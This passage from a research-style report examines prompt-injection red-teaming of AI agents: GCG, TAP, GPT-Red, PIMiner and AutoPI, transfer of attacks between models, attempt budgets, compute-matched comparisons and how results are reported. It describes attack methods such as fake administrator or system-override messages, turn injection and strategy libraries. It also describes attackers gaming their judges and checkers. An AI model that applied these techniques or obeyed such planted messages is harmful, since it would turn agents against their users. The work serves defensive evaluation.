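| GCG | weights | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP, with GPT-5 as the attacker | replies and tool calls | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP, with GPT-5-mini as the attacker | replies and tool calls | 36.6% | 10.7% |

In one domain, office work, universal GCG matched or exceeded TAP.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because TAP also had a capable language model writing its messages. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them, universal TAP did worse than universal GCG. Much of TAP's advantage therefore comes from skill at writing attacks, and an attacker without that skill may still do better with access to the target's weights.

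Gradients themselves seem to have added little. The control, run on office-work and Slack tasks, replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlists with random tokens. The random version succeeded in about 33% of runs and the gradient version in about 25%. The random version also succeeded at least once on about 67% of task-goal pairs, compared with 50% for the gradient version. Hofer and colleagues also cite jailbreak research in which a local search without gradients did as well as gradient-based methods.

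If the loss changes irregularly from one token to another, replacements chosen using the gradient may be no better than random ones. They may also resemble each other, so the search explores fewer possibilities. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the loss is too irregular for local gradients to help much. The control covers only one small model and two domains, so it doesn't establish that gradients make an attack worse.

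The exact probabilities, which both versions of GCG used, may have been more useful. Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks needed far fewer queries with token probabilities than without, which supports this. But even an exact probability can mislead. GCG was raising the probability that the agent would say it agreed to the attacker's goal, and an agent can say so without making the right tool call. The judge that guided TAP had much the same weakness.

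The form of the attack mattered at least as much as the gradients did. On office tasks, GCG succeeded about 14% of the time when it placed half of its optimised tokens before the statement of the goal and half after it. The rate was about 8% when the same number of tokens all came before the statement, and about 3% when they all came after it. Someone with access to the weights could let a language model choose the form and wording of the attack, then use exact probabilities to compare the model's drafts. GPT-Red can already do something similar when its query tool returns log-likelihoods.

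## Whether what the attacker learns holds outside the test

An attack that works in the test may exploit a weakness in the target or only a quirk of the test. An attack that works because the email assistant obeys anyone who claims to be an administrator will probably work on other users and requests, but one that depends on the order in which the simulated inbox lists its messages probably won't.

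The score of a message $x$ in the test mixes the two:

$$S_{\text{test}}(x) = S_{\text{real}}(x) + e(x),$$

where $S_{\text{real}}(x)$ is how often the message would work on the live system and $e(x)$ is the part of the score that comes from the test. The search keeps the message with the highest total and can't see the parts separately. It therefore favours messages with a large $e$, and the more messages it tries, the larger the $e$ it is likely to find.

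Luck alone can produce this effect. If an attacker tries 20 messages once each, and each has a 5% chance of working, it has a 64% chance of at least one success. If it then keeps a message that worked, that message will still work only 5% of the time.

### How an attack comes to fit the test

The simplest case is a search that uses only one scenario. If every attempt on the email assistant involves the same user, request and three emails, the attacker's message can depend on any of them to work. Testing the finished message on new scenarios shows whether it does.

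A simulated environment may also behave differently from the real one. IPI Arena is a set of 41 injection scenarios released from the public competition that OpenAI replicated for GPT-Red. A language model simulates the agent's tools, so an attack could succeed because the simulated bank accepts a payment that a real bank would reject. When Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI on this benchmark, they used Qwen3.6-35B as the target, the attacker, the tool simulator and the judge. A quirk of that model could have helped an attack at several points, and only a run with other models in some of those roles would show whether it did.

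An attacker that learns from a judge may learn only to satisfy the judge, for instance by getting the assistant to promise to send an email without actually sending it. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* to check for this. They trained Qwen3-8B to attack chat models from a plain description of a goal, such as generating malware. During training, a language model graded the target's replies against a rubric that another model had written for that goal. The researchers then tested the attacker on new goals and measured success with detectors they had kept out of training. These detectors came from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models.

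The trained attacker still did better than the original Qwen3-8B, so it must have learned more than how to satisfy its judge. The detectors make errors too, but the attacker had no chance to learn them. However, the targets in this experiment only wrote text, so the judge couldn't mistake a promise for an action.

An attacker might also use facts that nobody outside the test could have. Suppose it can read the checker's code and sees that the checker searches all outgoing mail for the attacker's address, including emails that failed to send. It could then score a success with an email that was never sent. Withholding the code doesn't fully prevent this, because the attacker can work out some of the checker's rules from its verdicts.

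The wording of a test's instructions can have the same effect. In one case that Wallace and colleagues publish, the system prompt told the target to report the first European car brand in "the attacker's message". GPT-Red labelled the first brand as a row from a database and a later one as the attacker's message, and the target reported the later one. GPT-Red had tested five variants of this attack five times each, and four of them worked every time. But the attack depended on a phrase that a real product's system prompt would hardly ever contain. Real products may well have the same weakness of accepting labels supplied by an attacker, but testing for it would require a different message.

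Attacks of this kind can also end up in the tests developers use to measure progress. One of OpenAI's benchmarks for GPT-5.6 is made up of attacks by an attacker that specialised in exploiting ambiguities in the task or the reward function. A model could improve on such a benchmark partly by learning how the checker applies unclear rules. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and errors in the rewards sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

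### Other tasks and other models

Hofer and colleagues tested how well their universal attacks worked on tasks that the search had not used. They grouped the 80 task-goal pairs by whether the search had used the user's task, the attacker's goal, both or neither. They also kept the whole travel domain out of the search.

On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP did almost as well on travel tasks as on the pairs it had trained on. Its messages often posed as a system override, which fits booking a flight as well as paying a bill. Universal GCG lost more of its success on unfamiliar tasks, probably because its strings of tokens depended more on the surrounding text.

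On GPT-5, the TAP messages worked at least as well on new combinations of task and goal within the three training domains, but they failed in all 480 runs on travel. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the messages had overfitted to the training domains rather than to particular tasks. The messages' overall success rate of 4.7% implies a rate of about 6% in the other three domains. At that rate, the travel runs would have produced about 30 successes, so bad luck in individual runs can't explain why there were none. But all 480 runs used the same four messages, and GPT-5 may be harder to attack on travel tasks. A search that trained on travel tasks would help to separate these explanations.

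Hofer and colleagues also tested GCG messages optimised on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 task-goal pairs. The rates in the first row are so high because the test included only messages that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

| Target | Known-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
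| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The attacks almost completely failed on three of the four models from other companies. Hofer and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to differences in architecture and training. Size alone doesn't explain them, because the attacks kept working on Qwen models up to about sixty times larger than the one used in the search.

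The universal messages also transferred better from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, keeping 76% of their original success rate while the known-task messages kept 40%. A message fitted to one scenario may be fitted more closely to how one model reacts to that scenario. Some of the known-task messages may also have succeeded on Qwen3-4B by chance, which would exaggerate their decline.

All of these attacks came from one small model. Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimising on several models at once could improve transfer to other families. They did not transfer TAP's messages between models in the same way, but they cite the public competition, in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. TAP's claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5, its other target.

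A developer shouldn't take failed transfer as evidence that a model is safe. Fewer than 1% of the transferred GCG attacks worked on GPT-5 in the main experiment, but TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, reached 4.7%.

Adding a defence changes the target much as replacing the model does. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had succeeded against an undefended Qwen3.6-35B agent and replayed each one once with a defence in place. Across 351 scenarios, 7.7% of the injections worked again with Progent, 8.3% with ROPE and 2.6% with DRIFT. These figures are a lower bound on the risk from AutoPI, which had no chance to adapt its messages to the defences. Part of the drop may also be due to chance, since an injection that worked once might have failed on a second try even without a defence.

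### Training against one defender or several

A trained attacker can fail to transfer in two ways. The attacks it has already written may not work on a new target, or it may be unable to write new ones that work. GPT-Red's training gives some evidence on both.

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it became better at breaking that defender but worse at breaking others, and more likely to repeat one strategy. If the defender learns too, an attack that relies on a quirk of the defender's current version soon stops earning rewards. In one run where both learned, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against defenders from every stage of training.

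In another experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed defenders. Wallace and colleagues then replayed the attacks that had succeeded against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which Wallace and colleagues take as evidence that the attacker had learned to probe each model and fit its attack to the weaknesses it found.

An attacker's skill can therefore transfer well even when the messages it has already written do not. The final GPT-Red succeeded in most of the scenarios in OpenAI's replica of the public competition, none of which were in its training. Access to such an attacker would be more useful to a criminal than a collection of its old messages.

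Two of the training rules described earlier limit what GPT-Red can gain from the test itself. The zero reward for invalid attacks matters most for realism. Without it, the easiest way to succeed might be to alter something no real attacker controls, such as the format in which a search tool returns its results. What counts as invalid varies with the kind of attack:

- If GPT-Red replaces an image that the user's task depends on, the new image must keep the facts needed to complete the task.
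- In jailbreak training, the program rejects a request that already contains the forbidden content and only asks for something like a translation, because the answer would tell the attacker nothing new.
- The program also rejects jailbreaks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

GPT-Red's rule rewards only the final attack, which the program runs again from scratch, so training favours attacks that work reliably over those that worked once by luck. In the earlier example, the attacker sends 20 messages that each work 5% of the time. It would earn a reward in 64% of its searches if any success during the search counted, but in only 5% under this rule.

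Rerunning the final attack doesn't correct for a checker that makes the same mistake every time. The validity rules depend partly on language models, which an attacker may also learn to fool. Wallace and colleagues say these checks are highly effective, but they base this on a qualitative assessment and give no error rate.

### From a simulation to a live agent

GPT-Red's attack on the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office directly tested whether an attack developed in simulation also works on a real system. It worked on the live agent even though GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of the agent's model and the software around it.

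The message posed as one from a trusted administrator, so its success depended on how the agent decided whom to trust. The agent probably decided this in much the same way in both settings. An attack that relied on a particular customer's order or the simulated shop's stock would have been more likely to fail on the live agent.

According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), the simulation closely mirrored the real deployment. The case is good evidence that attacks developed on an accurate copy can work on the live agent, but it doesn't show how accurate the copy has to be. To find out, a developer could change the simulation one part at a time, for instance by using a different model or renaming the tools, and see when the resulting attacks stop working on the live agent. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and testing of new safeguards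 was under way in July 2026.

Outsiders can sometimes build an accurate copy of the target. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, point out that several coding agents, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, are open source. Anyone can run this software privately and watch each step. Wang and colleagues therefore let their attacker, PIMiner, see every step of the target's work while PIMiner prepares its attacks. During testing, PIMiner sees only the final output and whether the attack succeeded.

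### Knowledge from earlier tests

PIMiner prepares by building a library of attack strategies, which starts empty. After PIMiner attacks a set of scenarios, a language model reads the results and writes or updates a file for each strategy. Each file records which targets and tasks the strategy suits, a general template, examples, and the conditions under which the strategy fails. For each new scenario, another model selects up to three of these files, and the attacker reads them before it writes its first message.

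Wang and colleagues built the library using four target models and 20 scenarios each from AgentDojo and IPI Arena. They then tested PIMiner on other scenarios from the same benchmarks, with ten attempts per scenario. On GPT-5.1, it broke 53.3% of the AgentDojo scenarios and 61.9% of the IPI Arena scenarios. On Claude Opus 4.5, it broke only one scenario from each benchmark. Neither model had been used to build the library.

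Wang and colleagues compared PIMiner with a version that remembered only its attempts on the current scenario. Across four unfamiliar targets, the full version's average success rate was about 20 percentage points higher with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and 18 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of this gain came from the current test rather than earlier ones, because the full version also kept notes on the scenarios it had already attacked. The library from earlier tests also helped on its own with either attacker, though by less than the library and notes together. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, adding the library to PAIR raised its success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 14% to 52%.

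Experience with the actual target may still give an attacker an advantage. Wang and colleagues compared PIMiner on AgentDojo with PISmith, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each target. PIMiner did better on GPT-5-nano, by 53% to 38%, but it had used that model to help build its library. On the two models that were new to PIMiner, PISmith did better, by 78% to 73% and by 81% to 63%. The comparison is approximate because PIMiner's figures come from only 30 scenarios per model and PISmith's come from its own paper.

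Damianakis and Psounis compared PIMiner with another attacker trained in advance, the one from *Climbing the Hill* (2026) whose successes almost always involved a claim of authority. That attacker was trained by reinforcement learning in three stages, against increasingly robust targets. The table shows the share of AgentDojo scenarios each attacker broke on the first attempt, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

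| Attacker | Preparation | First attempt |
|---|---|---|
| *Climbing the Hill* | a related benchmark and other target models | 42.6% |
| PIMiner | AgentDojo and Qwen3.6-35B | 31.9% |
| Fixed template | none | 10.4% |

An attacker has no feedback on a scenario before its first attempt, so feedback can't explain these differences. PIMiner had practised on this benchmark and target, so its 31.9% may partly reflect familiarity with the test. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* had practised on neither, which makes its higher rate better evidence that attack skills transfer to new benchmarks and targets. But training alone doesn't explain the gap between that attacker and the template, because both trained attackers can write a message for the scenario, while the template is nearly the same every time. An untrained model writing its own first message would be a fairer baseline.

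The results on IPI Arena show little sign that PIMiner had merely memorised its training scenarios. It broke 7 of the 20 scenarios used to build its library and 9 of the other 21. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke 7 and 8 of the same two groups, so PIMiner had no visible advantage on its training scenarios, although a difference of two or three scenarios would be hard to detect. The AgentDojo template broke none of the 41. This may be partly because IPI Arena has stricter criteria, which often require the agent to hide the attack from its user, and partly because the template was written specifically for AgentDojo.

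Knowledge from earlier tests helped much less against a more robust model. With 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke 87.4% of AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B but only 5 of 97 on Claude Haiku 5.5. PIMiner also broke 5, and the fixed template broke 4 with one attempt per scenario. Lack of practice on strong models can't fully explain the drop, because the training for *Climbing the Hill* had included models up to GPT-5.6 Terra.

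## What a measured success rate shows

The best attacker that Damianakis and Psounis ran against Claude Haiku 5.5 broke 6 of 97 scenarios. A developer might cite that 6% to show that the model has a weakness, to put an upper limit on its robustness, or to estimate how often real attackers would succeed. Each claim depends on different facts about what the attacker had to work with.

### Three claims and the access they need

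One success shows that a weakness exists if the checker confirms it and it happens again on a rerun. The attacker may have used any help to find the message, including the model's weights, as long as the finished message contains nothing a real attacker would lack.

The claim that a system is no more robust than some level concerns the best possible attack, which a test may not find. If $\mathcal{A}_I$ is again the set of attacks open to an attacker with information $I$, and $S(A)$ the share of scenarios that attack $A$ breaks within a fixed budget, the system's robustness is

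$$R_I = 1 - \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_I} S(A) \le 1 - S(A_{\text{test}}),$$

where $A_{\text{test}}$ is the attack that the test ran. Haiku 5.5 therefore withstands the best attacker with AutoPI's information and budget in at most about 94% of these scenarios. The same limit applies to a better-informed attacker, but it may not apply to one who, unlike AutoPI, doesn't know the user's task.

The limit is also imprecise, because 6 successes in 97 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 13%. Damianakis and Psounis describe AutoPI's success rate on this model as 20% to 50% higher than the other adaptive attackers' rates, but the difference is 6 successes against 5, and 6 against 4 on a smaller set.

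A low success rate doesn't show that a system is robust, because the inequality gives only an upper limit on robustness. A more skilful attacker with the same information might do better, as GPT-5 did when it replaced GPT-5-mini in the universal attacks of Hofer and colleagues. Damianakis and Psounis used one open model, Qwen3.6-35B, to write all of AutoPI's messages, so a stronger model might succeed against Haiku 5.5 in more than 6% of the scenarios. Google writes in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that weak attacks "do little to inform us" of how susceptible a system is.

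A search can also miss a whole kind of attack. Damianakis and Psounis write $R_c$ for the share of scenarios in which a system withstands the best attacker limited to one class of techniques, $c$. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains all the classes and a test tries only those in $\mathcal{T}$, then

$$\min_{c \in \mathcal{T}} R_c \ge \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R_c,$$

so the test overstates robustness unless it includes the class to which the system is weakest.

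Their example is the test of Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned earlier, taken from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They report that the general attacker had 150 attempts at each scenario, and that the constrained one had to use turn injection, which makes planted text look like a new turn in the conversation. The general search gave a valid upper limit of 60% on the model's robustness. The narrower search lowered that limit to 36%, and another search might lower it further.

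To estimate how often real attackers succeed, a test needs to include the product's own defences, realistic requests, and an attacker with only an outsider's information and feedback. Even then, it doesn't measure how often attacks reach users. Suppose an email assistant handles a million sessions a day, one session in 10,000 includes a planted message, and 2% of those messages work. Two attacks then succeed each day. The test can supply the 2%, but the developer has to take the other two numbers from its own records or guess them.

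Damianakis and Psounis also caution that attackers outside their test's scope could succeed more often than the measured rates. The attackers they tested could write only text, for example, and couldn't choose where to put it.

### How the number of attempts changes the rate

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

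$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

An attack that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A developer could truthfully report either figure as the success rate from the same test.

Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news article, reports that the new Google model followed hidden instructions in only 0.7% of test cases. That percentage alone doesn't show whether a case is one attempt or a scenario in which the attacker had 150 attempts. If a case is one attempt, an attacker who makes 150 independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is a 150-attempt scenario, the model resisted the attacker almost completely.

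Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. It is too high when some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose attempts always succeed on one scenario in 100 and never succeed on the other 99. The success rate per attempt is 1%, and after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has still broken only 1% of them.

The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke 42.6% of AgentDojo scenarios on its first attempt against Qwen3.6-35B. If each further attempt independently had the same chance of success, it would break 99.6% of scenarios within ten, but in Damianakis and Psounis's test it had broken only 87.4% after 100 attempts. The attacker writes all its messages for a scenario before it sends any, so it can't learn from failures, and the shortfall must come mainly from differences between scenarios.

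Some scenarios may be unbreakable because the target model can't carry out the attacker's task. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this by giving the target each injected task directly, as if the user had asked for it, up to 50 times. The share of tasks it completed at least once is a rough upper limit on any attack's success rate, and they note that most evaluations don't report such a limit. Gemma3-4B, a small open model, resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer of its users' tasks. Hofer and colleagues suggest that it may have seemed more robust partly because it couldn't follow complicated instructions from anyone.

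The formula underestimates the success rate when the attacker improves from one attempt to the next, as the sequential attacker of Wallace and colleagues did. An attacker can also waste attempts on near-copies of a message that has already failed, which lowers the actual success rate.

Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5 show that the success rate per attempt is a poor guide to how many scenarios are at risk. Known-task attacks succeeded in 4.5% of runs and universal attacks in 4.7%. If the 24 runs on each task-goal pair had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every pair, both kinds of attack would have succeeded at least once on about two-thirds of the pairs. Known-task attacks did so on only about 14% of pairs, and universal attacks on about 30%.

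Which rate to report depends on the threat. A company whose users will each see a planted email once would want the rate per attempt. A company worried about an attacker who can keep emailing one executive would want the share of scenarios broken within a budget, and the per-attempt rate of 4.7% would badly understate that risk.

An attacker may also make fewer attempts than its stated budget allows. On IPI Arena, AutoPI had up to 529 attempts per scenario, but the model writing its messages declined some of the goals. AutoPI ran the target an average of 378 times per scenario in the scenarios it never broke.

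### Comparing attackers at equal cost

Giving every attacker the same number of attempts may still be unfair, because some attempts take far more compute than others. PIMiner's attacker generates about ten thousand tokens per attempt, and Damianakis and Psounis found that 100 attempts by AutoPI could use less compute than 10 by PIMiner. They therefore compared attackers at an equal compute budget of about 51 GPU-hours, the amount AutoPI's full search used on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

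The table includes a second version of AutoPI that only rewrites AgentDojo's fixed template. This version used only three-quarters of the budget, so its success rate might have been slightly higher if it had used all of it.

| Attacker | GPU-seconds per attempt | The same, with training | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Climbing the Hill* | 1.8 | at least 4.7 | 41 | 84.1% |
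| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 0.6 | 0.6 | 601 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 14.4 | 14.5 | 32 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, full search | 0.6 | 0.6 | 529 | 42.9% |

An attempt by the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* uses less compute than one by AutoDojo, which needs no training and uses 2.9 GPU-seconds per attempt, but it uses more if its earlier training is counted. Counting the training doesn't change the order of the attackers by success rate in this comparison. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* came first either way, and when training wasn't counted, it had enough compute for all 100 of its attempts and broke 87.4% of scenarios.

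That result depends on how Damianakis and Psounis allocated the training compute. They estimated the training at 78 GPU-hours and spread it over the roughly 99,000 attempts the attacker made on two benchmarks. If they had counted all of it toward the AgentDojo test, the training alone would have exceeded the 51 GPU-hours, and the attacker that came first could not have made a single attempt. If a developer instead used the trained attacker for more than about 255,000 attempts, its average GPU time per attempt would fall below AutoDojo's again. The 78 GPU-hours are also a low estimate, because the real training ran against commercial models and nobody has published what that cost.

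A developer deciding which attacker to build should count the training, but someone estimating the resources a criminal would need should leave it out, at least in this case, because anyone can download the trained attacker.

A developer who wants varied attacks for training a model could reasonably prefer an attacker with a lower success rate. At 529 attempts, AutoPI broke 67.0% of scenarios by rewriting the template and 42.9% with its full search. But the successful attacks from the full search covered 31 of the 34 techniques in its catalogue, while those from template rewriting covered 20.

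### What developers disclose

Developers have published more about their test attackers in recent years, but rarely in a form that allows comparison. Shi and colleagues set out what their attacker on Gemini controlled, knew and could observe. Wallace and colleagues do much the same for GPT-Red, and for some tests they plot the success rate against the number of queries, so readers can find the rate for the query budget they choose. But they describe GPT-Red's access only for its training as a whole, and write that the attacker "sometimes" saw the full trajectory and "often" the token probabilities. Readers need to know which of these it had in a given test to interpret that test's success rate.

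Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's and Google's latest reports for the advice that testers should state the attempt budget behind each number. Even a long report can be hard to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's 217-page report, thezvi complains of being unable to work out what some of the scores mean. The complaint is about the report in general, not the prompt injection tests in particular.

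Results based on the same benchmark can involve attackers with different access to the target. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report results based on the public competition behind IPI Arena. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from it. OpenAI also had GPT-Red write new attacks, and that result is more informative about an attacker that can adapt.

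Developers also differ in which defences they leave running during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic report some tests that they ran without their system-level or production safeguards. These tests measure the model alone, while customers use a product that has other protections around it.

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes several such protections: classifiers that scan emails and web pages before the model plans its actions, fixed rules about which links the agent may open, and a second agent that is meant to ask the user before any high-impact action. If a model acts on 5% of planted messages and these protections stop nine in ten of the resulting actions, the success rate against the product is 0.5%.

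That calculation holds only for messages written without the layers in mind, since an attacker who knows about the layers can aim for an action they allow. The developer therefore can't get a rate for the product by multiplying a rate measured on the model alone, and has to run the attacker against the whole product as well. The developer should also report how much useful work the product still does. In Damianakis and Psounis's replay tests, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE cut the share of users' tasks the agents completed by 18 to 32 percentage points.

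### A report on the email assistant

Suppose the developer of the email assistant publishes a success rate of 12%. The table uses invented details to show what a reader would need to know to interpret that figure. The reader could conclude that the assistant has a weakness, and that an attacker with at least this much access can break at least roughly 12% of these scenarios while the confirmation step is off. The figure would not estimate how often outsiders succeed, because the test gave the attacker the user's request and switched off the confirmation step, which outsiders would face.

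| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | The attacker writes the body of one email. It cannot change the sender's address, the user's request, the system prompt or the tools. |
| Advance knowledge | The attacker has its goal, the user's request and the tool list with argument names. It does not have the system prompt, the passport number or any description of the defences. |
| Feedback | After each attempt, the attacker sees the checker's verdict, the assistant's reply and its tool calls. It sees no reasoning and no token probabilities. |
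| Budget | The attacker has 100 attempts at each of 50 scenarios and stops at the first success. Drafts that break the rules count as attempts. |
| Earlier training | The attacker trained for 80 GPU-hours on another benchmark, against two other models. It had never met this assistant. |
| Defences active | The filter on incoming mail is on. The step that asks the user to confirm a new recipient is off. |
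| Result | The attacker broke 6 of 50 scenarios (12%). The developer reran each successful message ten times with new conversations and new passport numbers, and 21 of the 60 runs succeeded. |
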